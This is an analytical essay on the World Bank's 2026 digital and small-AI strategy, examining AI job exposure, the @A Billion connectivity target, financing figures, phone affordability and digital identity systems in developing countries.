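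The method also doesn't account for outsourcing. A call-centre worker in the Philippines could lose her job because a bank in Ohio buys a voice agent, even if no Philippine employer adopts AI. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, and in South Asia generative AI cut monthly listings by about 20 per cent for the white-collar jobs it could most easily replace. Other research has found no effect, or an increase in outsourcing because AI made the workers more productive. A single platform is weak evidence about a whole industry, and a fall in listings may not mean an equal fall in jobs, but the South Asian result is hard to dismiss.

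The 4.5 per cent figure understates how much these losses matter. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2 per cent of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19 per cent of growth. Such work is also one of the few ways for educated young people to enter the middle class, and the Bank says there are too few jobs for them.

The scores are also becoming outdated, because the ILO index dates from 2025 and AI systems have since become much better at carrying out long tasks on their own. The Bank's economists allow for this with two scenarios for 2035, both starting from today's level of about a quarter of occupations exposed. In the slower scenario, 2.5 per cent of the remaining occupations become exposed each year, and the share of exposed jobs in developing countries reaches only 25 per cent. In the faster one, the rate is 10 per cent a year because AI also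 learns to do physical work. About three-quarters of occupations would then be exposed, along with more than half of all jobs in developing countries. These countries are protected for now because so much of their work is manual, and good, cheap robots would remove that protection.

### A century in a decade

The World Development Report claims that AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Developing countries have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and training enough of them can take generations. AI could supply some of their knowledge directly, over phones that people already have. The report's overview and its chapter on the economy contain no calculation to support the comparison between a decade and a century.

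The supply of doctors illustrates what the claim would require. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7. The number per head would have to grow by 1.8 per cent a year to reach that average in a century, and by 19 per cent a year to reach it in ten years. No region can train doctors that fast, so software would have to do a large part of their work.

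So far the measured gains are much smaller. In Bangladesh, AI screening for diabetic eye disease raised the number of patients a clinic could see each day by nearly 40 per cent. That is an excellent result, but a century's progress in a decade requires progress ten times as fast, and patients who test positive still need someone to treat them. The evidence is also limited. The Bank reports that of 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, only 17 tested a tool for frontline health workers in a poor setting well enough to show that it caused an improvement in health, quality of care or efficiency.

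The Bank's case for speed rests partly on how fast AI has spread. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. The comparison is not quite like for like, because ChatGPT arrived on phones and networks that had taken decades to spread, and opening a website is a much smaller step than electrifying a factory. The Bank's economists point out that factories had to change their layout before they benefited from electricity, and that offices took years to reorganise around computers.

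The Bank's growth estimates are the strongest evidence against the claim, at least if it refers to incomes. In the most optimistic case, AI raises the growth rate that developing economies can sustain during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year. Over ten years, an economy would grow by 61 per cent instead of 49 per cent. Without AI, it would take just under 12 years to reach the same size.

Advanced economies gain far more in the same scenario, going from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to faster adoption in rich countries. These estimates assume that present rates of adoption continue, and poorer countries could do better by catching up. But the Bank's economists think the gap in AI use is more likely to widen, from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035.

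The claim is easier to defend for particular services. A village that has never had a farm adviser could get a passable AI adviser within a year, whereas waiting for the government to train and send a person might have taken generations. That would be a big change for the village, but it is much narrower than what the Bank promised in its announcement.

### The conditions

The Bank makes even the broad claim conditional. Governments would have to act quickly to close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and the quality of public institutions. The figures for Sub-Saharan Africa show how far some of them have to go:

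- 32 per cent of rural schools have no regular electricity
- 68 per cent have no consistent internet connection
- 89 per cent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text

A programme like the one in Benin City, with a chatbot in a school computer lab, could not run in most of these schools. A tutor on WhatsApp would solve part of the problem, since it needs a charged phone and a mobile signal but no school connection. Pupils who can't follow a written question would still need a tool that speaks a language they understand, and probably a teacher as well.

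The Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in the region by 2030, through a programme called Mission 300. There is no comparable shortcut for skills and institutions, which the Bank's economists accept improve slowly. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of making up a century in ten years, because a country that spends most of the decade connecting its schools and teaching its children to read will have little time left to catch up.

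## October 2026: the launch, the targets and the money

The claim about a century's progress in a decade came back in a stronger form in October. The World Bank and the IMF held their annual meetings in Bangkok from 12 to 18 October, and the effect of AI on jobs and growth was a main topic. According to the headline of Poosuwan's (2026) report on the meetings for the Thai news site ThaiPublica, the Bank expects "tiny AI" to cut the time economic development takes from a century to a decade. In August the Bank had said only that AI in general "could" do this, and had attached a long list of conditions.

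### From Bangkok to Seoul

Private investment was the other big subject in Bangkok. The Development Committee, made up of ministers who advise the governors of the Bank and the IMF, had its paper *Private Capital Mobilization and Jobs* (2026) on the agenda for 15 October. Banga addressed the full meeting on 16 October. The Guardian's interview about small AI with Paschal Donohoe, the Bank's chief knowledge officer, followed on 18 October, the last day of the meetings. By 19 October Banga was in Seoul for talks with South Korea's finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, and the Bank launched the strategy there on 20 October.

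The World Bank launched the strategy in Seoul at the Global AI and Digital Summit, which it held with South Korea's Ministry of Finance and Economy and its Ministry of Science and ICT. This was the third summit in the series and had "AI" added to its name, though Paul (2026) mistakenly called it "inaugural" in *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access*. The Bank held its first Global Digital Summit in March 2024, and its statement on the March 2025 meeting, carried by eTrade for all, described that one as the second.

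South Korea's finance ministry said about 900 people from some 160 countries took part in the summit and called it the largest so far, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). The ministry described a three-day event opening on 20 October, but the World Bank's event page, *Global AI and Digital Summit* (2026), gives the dates as 19 to 22 October. Attendance was by invitation, though the Bank planned to stream some sessions.

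The Bank announced that the main session on launch day would feature Banga; Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's digital minister; Hoshik Shin of the Korean company Tridge; and Kate Kallot, founder of the data company Amini. The World Bank's *Global AI & Digital Summit 2025* (2026), a page with the wrong year in its title, also lists May Habib, head of the American AI company Writer.

The next day's session was to include Donohoe, ministers from Togo and Indonesia, the heads of two smaller companies, and Michael Kremer, whom the Bank now lists as its chief economist. Kremer shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study poverty. That background is promising for the job because few such experiments have tested small AI.

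The companies on these two panels were mostly much smaller than those at the 2024 summit, where the speakers included the heads of Microsoft and Verizon. The choice fits the Bank's argument that local start-ups should build the tools. The Bank also scheduled a Small AI for Development Hackathon for 3 and 4 October, and offered the winning teams a chance to present in Seoul. A team can build a prototype on an existing model in a weekend, but the trials in Kenya and Ghana suggest that it takes longer to find out whether people use the tool and benefit from it.

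South Korea also pledged a shared AI hub. Lee told the summit that the country was working on it with six multilateral development banks, including the World Bank, and that it would bring together the banks' AI cooperation centres in South Korea. Lee and Banga had also discussed using South Korean nuclear technology to give developing countries a stable power supply. South Korea evidently has a commercial interest in selling reactors as well as experience to share, and nuclear plants are far removed in scale from small AI.

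### What the Bank announced

In the launch announcement, Banga called small AI "AI for the people", as the World Bank quoted him. AI is only one of four areas of action, however. The World Bank describes them roughly as follows:

- The Bank will help countries fill gaps in their networks, from undersea cables to the last link to homes, schools and clinics, and will plan electricity and internet together where both are missing.
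- It will work with phone makers, mobile operators, lenders and refurbishers to lower the cost of basic smartphones and data, and to let more people pay in instalments.
- It will support digital identity, payments and secure data sharing, and train people in digital skills, including skills for particular jobs.
- It will help countries get the connections, computing power, local data and skills that AI needs, with an emphasis on small AI.

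Safeguards for privacy, cybersecurity and protection against fraud apply across all four.

Little of this was new in October. By June the World Bank's website already listed the same four areas under the heading "Strategy", with digital safeguards across all of them. The launch did name one part of the AI work, the AI Infrastructure and Readiness Initiative, through which countries would share rented computing power. IANS reported that the initiative would focus first on Africa and Latin America.

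The descriptions of the four areas contain no numbers, such as a price for an affordable phone or a number of schools to connect. The press release seems to be the only version of the strategy that reporters worked from. Paul's link to the strategy led to the release, and IANS's account has no total budget, list of countries or deadlines. A fuller document may well exist, since the Bank's staff had been referring to a digital strategy for almost a year and Patchamuthu lists it among the things that will guide future projects. But nobody can tell from the announcement how much the Bank will spend on each area, which countries will go first, or what other work it will scale back.

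Unlike the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank (ADB) set dates for its digital strategy. The strategy runs from 2026 to 2030 and covers many of the same topics, according to Digital Watch's *Asian Development Bank launches digital transformation strategy focused on AI and inclusion*. The ADB strategy lists cybersecurity, privacy and data governance as areas to work on, alongside connectivity and skills, whereas the World Bank treats the first three mainly as safeguards for everything else.

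### Counting to a billion

The World Bank's one large target with a date, called @A Billion, is to reach one billion people by 2030, 600 million of them using broadband and 400 million using digitally enabled services. The World Bank (2026) connects the target to two indicators, one for broadband connectivity and one for digitally enabled services, on its Scorecard, the table in which the Group reports its results. The older goal of connecting 300 million more women also contributes to the billion. The Bank could meet that goal if half of the 600 million broadband users were women.

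The World Bank's campaign page sets a target of a billion people using broadband "and" digitally enabled services, but its description of the Scorecard indicators uses "or". The difference matters because 600 million broadband users and 400 million service users make a billion people only if nobody belongs to both groups. Broadband users are the people most likely to use a digital payment or identity service, so the overlap could be large. If all 400 million service users were also among the broadband users, the total would be only 600 million people. The Spanish version of the page, *Transformación digital e IA*, describes the 400 million as using other services, but the same person could still use both broadband and another service.

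Ethiopia's total depends heavily on the counting rules. Besides the 4.1 million new broadband subscriptions, Patchamuthu credits the Bank's work there with better service for 10 million existing subscribers. The World Bank also says on its website that 15 million people have enrolled in Fayda, Ethiopia's new digital identity system. The totals below combine these figures in different ways and are not official Scorecard results.

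| What counts | Total for Ethiopia |
|---|---|
| New broadband subscriptions | 4.1 million |
| New subscriptions and improved existing ones | 14.1 million |
| All subscriptions plus identity enrolments, ignoring overlap | 29.1 million |
| The same groups, if every subscriber has also enrolled | 15 million |

The highest total is seven times the lowest, though both describe the same events in Ethiopia. Even the lowest only approximates the number of people, since one person may have two subscriptions and a family may share one. People may also enroll in a service without using it, as the mobile money figures from Niger suggest.

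The target would be extremely hard to reach if the Bank counted only people its work brought online after the launch. ITU estimated that the number of internet users grew by about 240 million in 2025. At that pace, roughly a billion people would come online in the 50 months between the launch and the end of 2030, and the Bank would have to be responsible for three in five of them to reach 600 million. That isn't plausible for an institution with a little over 60 digital projects. The Bank will more likely reach 600 million by including existing users whose service improves, people who would have come online anyway, or results from before the launch.

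Some results are easy to trace to the Bank. In Malawi, Wi-Fi supported by the Bank gave 83,000 students on more than 80 campuses affordable internet, and anyone could check this result campus by campus. But the Bank would need more than 7,000 programmes of that size to reach 600 million people.

Changes to a whole country's market can reach far more people, as in Ethiopia, but the Bank's share of the credit is much harder to establish. The Bank describes Kosovo's rate of high-speed subscriptions, one of the highest per household in Europe, as "a direct outcome" of its targeted investments. Those investments may have helped a great deal, but the Bank can't reasonably take credit for the whole national rate, because other operators had also built networks in Kosovo and households paid for their own subscriptions. The same problem would arise in nearly every project large enough to contribute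 much to the billion.

The effect of most programmes is hard to detect in national statistics, because ITU's estimates shift too much from year to year. The Bank could get more convincing evidence by connecting some districts earlier than others, ideally in random order, and comparing how many people started using the internet in each group. It could do this in just a few countries.

The EDISON Alliance, a coalition of companies, governments and civil society, had an earlier target of the same size. It aimed to connect a billion people to affordable digital services in health, education and finance by 2025. Devex reported from the 2024 summit that Verizon's head, Hans Vestberg, had helped to start the alliance in 2021. It could have met its target even though more than 2 billion people were still offline in 2025, because someone who already had a phone and then opened an online bank account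 could presumably count. The Bank could likewise reach its target of a billion people while the number of people offline hardly changes.

The 2030 deadline also leaves little time. In the Bank's projects of the 2000s, buying digital equipment and services took 27 months on average. If buying took as long for a project approved in January 2027, the equipment would be in place around April 2029, and people would have less than two years to start using it. Patchamuthu describes an AI tool called Project IQ that handles procurement paperwork. By the Bank's own figures, it cut delays by more than half and saved over $100 million in a pilot in Indonesia. If it worked as well in other countries, it might do more to help meet the deadline than many of the AI projects the Bank finances.

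### Six dollars a person

The Bank says its digital lending portfolio has reached a record $6 billion across more than 60 projects. Spread over a billion people, that is $6 each, a little more than it costs to run the Rori mathematics tutor for one Ghanaian pupil for eight months. Rori's running cost excludes the phone and network it needs, which someone else has already paid for.

Most of the $6 billion probably comes from IDA, which has a digital portfolio of 42 projects worth $4.98 billion, according to Patchamuthu. If the two figures use the same definition, the remaining $1 billion or so, across some 20 projects, is presumably IBRD lending to middle-income countries. The word "lending" suggests that the total excludes IFC's investments in companies and MIGA's guarantees. It probably also excludes digital components of other projects, of which IDA alone has 206. The Bank's total digital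 financing is therefore more than $6 a person.

The $6 billion is the total the Bank has committed to projects still under way, part of which it will already have paid out, so it is not new money for the strategy. A "record" portfolio may not mean much growth either. The Bank's evaluators counted $13 billion of lending for digital inclusion over the 11 financial years to 2021, or about $1.2 billion a year. If the typical project lasts five years, lending at that rate would produce a portfolio of about $6 billion. The evaluators may have used a broader definition of digital work, so the comparison is rough.

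The Bank also says these 60 or so projects are in more than 100 countries. Some projects cover several countries, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The Bank may have added the 38 countries with IDA digital projects to the 65 with other IDA projects that have digital components, which makes 103. That would count some countries twice and include projects that are not in the $6 billion. It may instead have used the number of countries where the Group operates, which IANS also gives as more than 100.

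In Ethiopia, IDA set aside $76 million to absorb the first losses on MIGA's guarantees, or about $19 for each new broadband subscription. That is three times the $6 available per person under @A Billion. The Bank may never have to pay out most of the $76 million, but the sum excludes IFC's financing and the years of work on the regulator and licences. Including the 10 million existing subscribers lowers the cost to about $5 each. The target and the portfolio therefore fit together reasonably well only if existing subscribers are counted.

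They could also fit if private investors put up most of the money. The same $76 million supported $1 billion of guarantees, a ratio of about 13 to 1. At that ratio, the Bank's entire $6 billion would support nearly $80 billion of guarantees, or $80 a person, but the Bank can't use all of it this way. Much of the portfolio pays for things no private investor would buy, such as identity systems and training. Also, few countries offer investors what Ethiopia did, a very large market that had been closed to them.

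The better figure for private capital is $112 billion, rather than the $120 billion Donohoe cited in his Guardian interview. It appears in *Jobs, Small AI, and Private Capital* (2026), the World Bank's summary of the Bangkok meetings. Banga also gave the $112 billion figure to the broadcaster CNBC on 27 October, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank’s Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets* (2026). He said it was the total for the past year and about three times the level of three years earlier, which would have been around $37 billion.

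That is fast growth, but the $112 billion covers everything the Group does, including power stations, banks and farming. If 5 per cent of it went to digital projects, which is a guess, that would be $5.6 billion a year, or about $23 for each of the billion people over the 50 months to the end of 2030. Private investment on that scale would be almost four times the Bank's digital portfolio. The digital share therefore matters more to the target than whether the total was $112 billion or $120 billion.

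The Development Committee's paper puts the world's pool of institutional capital, such as pension funds and insurers' reserves, at about $280 trillion. The $112 billion is 0.04 per cent of that. The paper says a shortage of finance is only part of the problem, because private investment stalls when conditions are wrong. Its proposed remedies include better guarantees, more equity and protection against exchange-rate swings. These can make a sound project less risky for investors, but they don't give a mobile operator enough paying customers in a village where people can barely afford data.

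Private money is therefore likely to go first to towns and to places where people already have a signal and might pay for a cheaper phone or data plan. That could still do a lot of good, since most people who are offline live in such places. Governments would have to cover much of the rest, including connections for remote schools and services that earn no revenue. They would also have to repay the Bank's loans, so part of the $6 billion would eventually come from their own budgets.

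In the CNBC interview, Banga said that the availability of capital was "not really an issue". He was comparing projects in emerging markets with the huge AI investments in rich countries, which have made some investors hesitate. His claim is easy to believe for a mobile network in Lagos, but capital will probably remain an issue for a mast in rural Niger unless the government or the Bank pays for most of it.

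## The plan for networks, phones and digital services

A mast in rural Niger is a poor investment because it stands at the end of a long chain of cables and serves few people, most of whom can spend very little. The strategy's first area covers these cables, and the next two cover the price of phones and data, and the services and skills that could make being online worth the cost.

### From the seabed to the village

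When someone in a Malawian village opens a web page stored in Europe, the data usually reaches Africa through an undersea cable. It crosses a neighbouring country by fibre, because Malawi has no coast, and then travels along Malawi's backbone, the long-distance lines between its towns. A mobile tower near the village sends it to the phone by radio.

An undersea cable can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Usually so many people use it that each user's share is small, but small islands have too few users for that. IDA helps pay for Kiribati's international connection, and Patchamuthu says this support lowers the wholesale price local internet companies pay.

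Monopoly is a separate problem that can arise wherever there is only one route. If one company owns the only landing station, the building where a cable comes ashore, its rivals have to pay its price to reach the rest of the world. A landlocked country has the same problem if only one company can carry its traffic to the coast. Within a country, digging the trench is most of the cost of a fibre line, so building a second line beside the first is usually wasteful, and the owner of the first can overcharge. A new mobile operator may have to rent capacity from the company whose customers it wants to win.

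Open-access rules make a cable's owner sell capacity to rivals on fair terms. The regulator has to set a price low enough for rivals to compete but high enough that companies still want to build new cables. Governments can also cut costs by making companies share towers, or by having road builders lay empty ducts for fibre. The World Bank concluded in May 2026 that such rules have to come before the cables or with them, because private investment otherwise stalls.

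The Bank is following roughly that order in the Philippines. With its support, the government lifted limits on foreign ownership, simplified building permits and adopted a common policy on towers. IFC then helped finance towers in rural areas. A series of policy loans supported the Konektadong Pinoy Act, which makes it easier for new internet companies to enter the market. The Digital Infrastructure Project, which runs from 2024 to 2028, is now paying for a government fibre backbone and connections to rural schools and clinics.

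The Bank says the earlier reforms contributed to a rise in internet use among Filipinos aged ten and over, from 43.0 per cent in 2019 to 67.3 per cent in 2024. The reforms may have helped, but the pandemic also pushed people online everywhere in those years. The current project had barely started by 2024 and the act became law only in 2025, so neither can explain the rise.

In Malawi the Bank used government spending to attract companies. The Digital Malawi Project bought internet service for public offices in bulk, which gave companies a dependable customer and a reason to lay fibre. It also helped mobile operators pay to extend their networks into remote and poor areas. The Bank says the project extended connectivity to 8.5 million people and brought fibre to more than 500 hospitals and schools. Many small businesses in Malawi still do without digital tools because they cannot afford the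 devices or do not know how to use them, so the 8.5 million figure probably covers people who now live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

### The arithmetic of a village tower

An invented example shows what each policy can do for the last link. Suppose a tower costs $100,000 to build and $6,000 a year to run, and each customer brings in $2 a month. If the company borrows the full building cost for ten years at 11.6 per cent interest, it repays about $17,400 a year and needs about 975 paying customers to cover the repayments and running costs.

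The interest rate has three parts. The lender pays 6 per cent for the money and adds 2 per cent for its own costs and profit. The remaining 3.6 per cent covers expected losses, assuming that the borrower has a 6 per cent chance of defaulting each year and that the lender would then lose 60 per cent of the loan (6% × 60% = 3.6%).

If the Bank guarantees half of any loss, the lender's expected loss falls to 1.8 per cent and it can charge 9.8 per cent. The company also pays for the guarantee. If the fee is 1 per cent a year, the company's total cost is 10.8 per cent and it needs about 950 customers. If the fee is 1.8 per cent, it saves nothing. A guarantee therefore makes borrowing cheaper only if the guarantor charges less for the risk than the lender would, because it can manage the risk better or accepts a loss as a subsidy.

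A guarantee may help more by lengthening the loan than by lowering its interest rate. Lenders nervous about a country often want their money back quickly, and a guarantee can persuade them to wait. In this example, extending the loan from 10 years to 15 reduces the number of customers needed far more than the lower interest rate does.

| Change to the tower project | Paying customers needed |
|---|---|
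| None | 975 |
| Guarantee, ten-year loan | 950 |
| Guarantee, 15-year loan | 825 |
| Grid power halves the running costs, no guarantee | 850 |
| Two companies each build a tower, no guarantee | 1,950 |

The last row shows the benefit of sharing a tower. Two companies on one tower need only slightly more customers between them than one company would, because each adds some radio equipment but they share the mast. However, companies that share everything have less reason to compete on coverage or quality.

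The electricity row shows why the Bank wants to plan power and internet together where both are missing. Towers without a grid connection often run on diesel, which someone has to buy, deliver and guard against theft. A power line lowers that cost, and its poles can carry fibre. The tower also gives a small local grid a steady customer, which it might otherwise struggle to find.

None of this is enough for a village with 400 customers. They would bring in $9,600 a year, leaving $3,600 after running costs. That would repay a loan of about $21,000, so a public subsidy would have to cover the other $79,000, or nearly $200 per customer. The Bank's whole digital lending portfolio comes to $6 for each person in its target of a billion. Governments can keep such subsidies down by auctioning the contract to the company that asks for the least public money. They can also pay only once the tower works,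 and the World Bank's *Access* page lists these results-based subsidies among its tools. Paying on results protects taxpayers but favours large companies that can afford to build first and wait for the money.

A real guarantee may also cover less than the one in the invented example. MIGA mainly insures against political risks, so it would pay if a government seized the tower, but not if the villagers bought too little data. A lender worried about weak demand needs a credit guarantee, which pays out whatever the reason for the default.

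In Ethiopia, IDA's money covers the first losses on MIGA's guarantees. If claims came to $50 million, IDA would bear the whole loss. If they came to $200 million, IDA would bear $76 million and MIGA $124 million. The arrangement lets MIGA enter a risky market, but the most likely losses fall on money that rich countries gave to help the poorest countries.

### Why people with a signal stay offline

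GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), a report from the mobile operators' trade body, estimates that 3.1 billion people live within range of a mobile internet network but don't use it, and finds that 68 per cent of them own no mobile phone of any kind. Its estimate of this usage gap is well above ITU's, partly because it doesn't count as users the people who go online only on a shared or borrowed phone, about 9 per cent of the world's population.

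The cheapest new phone that can go online cost $54 in the median low- or middle-income country in 2024, or 16 per cent of average monthly income. In Sub-Saharan Africa the median entry-level smartphone cost less, at $39, but this was 26 per cent of monthly income, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. For the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries, an entry-level phone cost 44 per cent of a month's income by the end of 2025, and 76 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa, GSMA (2026) reported in September.

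People also have to pay for a phone all at once, whereas they can buy data in small amounts when they have the money. In Africa, mobile broadband covers 92 per cent of people, but only 28 per cent use it on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026).

GSMA estimated that 750 million people in the usage gap could afford a $50 phone, 950 million a $40 phone, 1.59 billion a $30 phone and 2.2 billion a $20 phone. A $30 phone could therefore help far more people than a modest discount on today's phones. These figures count people who could afford a phone, and fewer would choose to buy one.

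The $30 phone has since become much less likely. In the first quarter of 2026, memory cost more than twice as much as it had two quarters earlier. Its price then rose by another 80 to 90 per cent in the second quarter, to at least 3.6 times its level in the third quarter of 2025. GSMA says phones at $20 to $30 are no longer feasible. It blames demand from AI data centres, which means the AI boom is, for now, making phones more expensive for the poor farmers the Bank hopes it will reach. GSMA has an interest in cheaper handsets because its members sell mobile data, but the rise in memory prices is not in doubt.

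### Making phones cheaper

The Bank's tools for lowering the price, besides instalments, are tax reform, pooled buying, local manufacturing and refurbishment, according to the World Bank.

Taxes are the quickest to change. If import duty and sales tax add 25 per cent to the price of a phone, a $40 phone would cost $32 without them. But shops may keep part of the saving, and the government loses revenue on phones that people would have bought anyway. It can limit that loss by exempting only cheap models, as South Africa did in 2025 when it dropped its luxury tax on them.

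In **pooled buying**, several operators or governments place one large order for phones. The manufacturer can spread the cost of design, testing and software over more phones, and a big buyer is less likely to be served last when parts are scarce. But the buyers have to agree on one model, and whoever places the order is left with any phones that don't sell. Pooling does little to lower the price of memory, and neither does local assembly, which still relies on imported chips.

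**Refurbishment** avoids the memory problem, because a used phone already contains its chips. A refurbisher tests the phone, replaces the battery if necessary and sells it with a warranty. Buyers need to know how long the phone will get security updates, since an outdated phone can expose a mobile money account to fraud. Supply is also uncertain. If high prices lead people in richer countries to keep their phones longer, fewer used ones will reach poorer countries.

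The Bank began lending for phones more recently than for cables. In 2021 it approved a project in Rwanda, with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as co-lender, to help 250,000 households get smart devices. In November 2026 Côte d'Ivoire agreed to work with another organisation, GSMA, on cheaper smartphones, according to Telecompaper's *Cote d'Ivoire partners with GSMA to lower smartphone costs* (2026).

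### A $40 phone in twelve payments

Buying a phone in instalments spreads out the payments but usually raises the total price. Suppose a customer pays a $4 deposit on a $40 phone and the seller finances the other $36. Borrowing that money costs the seller $3 and collecting payments costs another $3, so the seller has to get back $42 over twelve months, or $3.50 a month if everyone pays in full.

Not everyone will. If the seller collects only part of what customers owe, those who do pay have to cover the rest.

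| Share of payments collected | Monthly payment | Total price, with deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.50 | $46 |
| 90% | $3.89 | $51 |
| 73% | $4.79 | $62 |
| 62% | $5.65 | $72 |

The costs are invented, but the bottom two collection rates come from a randomised trial in Uganda. In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) tested whether a lender could improve repayment of school-fee loans by remotely switching off borrowers' home solar kits. Customers whose kits the lender could lock repaid 73 per cent of what they owed on average, compared with 62 per cent for the others. They were also 19 percentage points more likely to repay in full.

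About two-thirds of the improvement came from borrowers making more effort to pay. The rest came from people who expected to have trouble paying and turned the loan down. The researchers could separate the two effects because they offered some customers a lockable loan and then unexpectedly gave them an ordinary one. In the journal version (Gertler, Green and Wolfram 2024), locking raised the lender's annual rate of return by 49 percentage points.

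Phone sellers use the same method. If a customer misses a payment, the lender locks the phone remotely until payments resume, as NBER's *A New Approach to Lending in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021) explains. The lender doesn't have to find the customer or resell a used phone. Collection rates for phones could be better or worse than for solar kits. The lender in Uganda had relaxed its usual rules and made larger loans for the trial, so a more careful lender should collect more. Even with locking, the Ugandan lender lost money on the riskiest third of borrowers, so a commercial seller would probably turn away many of the poorest customers unless someone guaranteed part of the losses.

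Locking is also hard on people who cannot pay. In the trial, the median borrower with a lockable kit went without it for 50 of the first 200 days. Many people fall behind on digital loans because of a temporary shock they could not control, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*. A locked phone could cut a farmer off from mobile money and farming advice just after a failed harvest. The Bank's strategy calls for "responsible" instalment plans. A reasonable minimum would be to keep emergency calls and incoming payments working and let customers pause repayments after a bad month.

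Instalments make the purchase affordable for more people, but not for the poorest. Someone for whom $40 is 76 per cent of a month's income earns about $53 a month. Monthly payments of $4.79 would take 9 per cent of that income for a year, before the cost of data.

### A phone or the cash

People also go without a phone for reasons other than price. *Smartphone Ownership, Economic Empowerment and Women's Property Rights* (Roessler, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 1,500 married women in Blantyre, Malawi, who did not own a phone. The researchers randomly assigned 800 to get a basic smartphone and training, half of them together with their husbands. Another 400 got about $70 in cash, the value of the phone, and 300 got nothing.

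Nine months later, only 18 per cent of the women who had received cash had a phone with them at the interview, compared with 11 per cent of those who had received nothing. The cash was enough to buy a smartphone, but most of the women who received it had spent it on something else, such as food or stock for a small business. Cash raised savings and household consumption more consistently than the phones did, although the phones also brought some gains in income or consumption.

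A phone subsidy therefore has to do better than giving people the money, and over nine months in Blantyre it didn't. The benefits of phones may take longer to appear. In an earlier experiment by Roessler in Tanzania, smartphones raised household consumption after 13 months. But about four in ten of the women who received phones in Malawi did not have one with them at the interview, because someone else was using it or it was no longer theirs. A programme that counts only the phones it hands out would overstate how many women have one to use.

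### One benefit payment, step by step

Once people have phones, governments can use them to deliver services. The World Bank's *Digital Public Infrastructure and Services* page lists payments from governments to individuals among the practical uses of digital public infrastructure. Ethiopia's Fayda identity system, for which the Bank approved $350 million in 2023, is one of its largest current projects of this kind. With shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange in place, a government could pay a farmer $20 after a drought in four steps:

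1. The ministry checks the farmer's number against the national identity register. The register should hold one record per person, so that nobody can claim twice under two spellings of a name.
2. The ministry's computer asks the land registry whether the farmer works land in the affected district, and the civil registry whether the farmer is alive. A well-designed exchange answers only "yes" or "no" and does not hand over the whole record.
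3. The treasury sends $20 to the bank or mobile money account linked to the farmer's number. A shared payment system lets the farmer choose any provider.
4. The farmer withdraws the money from a local agent, using a PIN or a fingerprint.

Without these systems, officials might have to draw up a list by hand and drive to the village with cash, and some of the money could disappear on the way. But each digital step can fail. If each of the four steps works for 97 per cent of people, and the failures are independent, all four work for 89 per cent. In a programme for a million farmers, about 115,000 would need help from a person.

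According to a World Bank slide presentation, countries with digital databases and trusted data sharing reach three times as many beneficiaries as countries without them. The comparison probably comes from relief payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing records plausibly helped governments find people quickly, but countries with good databases also tend to have more money and better-run ministries, so the systems can't explain the whole difference.

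Users also need skills. GSMA ranks a lack of digital skills as the second-largest barrier to mobile internet, after the cost of handsets. In Blantyre, Roessler and colleagues offered each woman either 1,500 kwacha in cash or 3,000 kwacha by mobile money at the end of the interview. Those who had received phones and training were 27 to 32 percentage points more likely to take the larger sum and have it sent to their own account. A woman without an account might sensibly take half the money in cash, but she could not do so if a government paid only by phone.

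### The case against the identity systems

The Bank says it has helped more than 80 countries with identity systems or civil registration, and more than 40 with digital government payments, according to Biometric Update's *New Digital Public Infrastructure program from World Bank aims for inclusivity*. The best-known criticism of this work is *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?*, which the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University's law school published in June 2022. It argues that the Bank and its partners have promoted identity as a tool for economic transactions, with India's Aadhaar system as a model, and neglected identity as legal status. Under such a system, a person from a minority whose citizenship the state disputes might get a number and a fingerprint record but no new rights. The centre also argued that there was little evidence of benefits and growing evidence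 of exclusion and surveillance.

Two large randomised trials in India by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar give some support to both sides. In Andhra Pradesh, payments through a biometric card reached workers on a public jobs scheme faster, less money went missing, and people did not lose access to the scheme. In Jharkhand, the state required Aadhaar checks before people could collect subsidised food. The requirement did not by itself reduce theft, and people who had not previously registered an ID received 10 per cent less food.

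Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand used similar technology under different rules. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card, while Jharkhand made passing a fingerprint check a condition of getting food. For a poor family, whether officials can override a failed check may matter more than the quality of the scanner.

Aadhaar is India's own system, but critics have also found problems in programmes that the Bank finances. In Jordan, the Bank funded a cash benefit that ranked families by poverty using 57 indicators, with data from several government databases. Human Rights Watch reported in *Automated Neglect* (2023) that the formula missed people in need, partly because it relied on crude signs of wealth such as owning a car. This is a failure of data exchange more than of identity, because the system could identify a family correctly and still rank its poverty wrongly.

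In Nigeria, where the Bank is helping to pay for the national identity system, the problem was the exposure of personal data. In June 2024, a year after Nigeria passed a data protection act, the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative reported that a website was selling people's national identity data for 100 naira, about 7 US cents. The identity agency denied that anyone had broken into its database. That may be true, but the data could also leak through the banks, phone companies and other firms that can look people up in the register.

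The Bank acknowledges many of these risks. It says on its website that weak privacy protection and poor cybersecurity can undermine trust, and that digital services may reproduce existing inequalities. It offers governments help with privacy laws, security and technical standards. A description of its programme on eTrade for all says that data misuse, information security and discrimination need close attention in design. The Bank and its partners have also published principles for identity systems, which call for universal access, limits on data collection and independent oversight.

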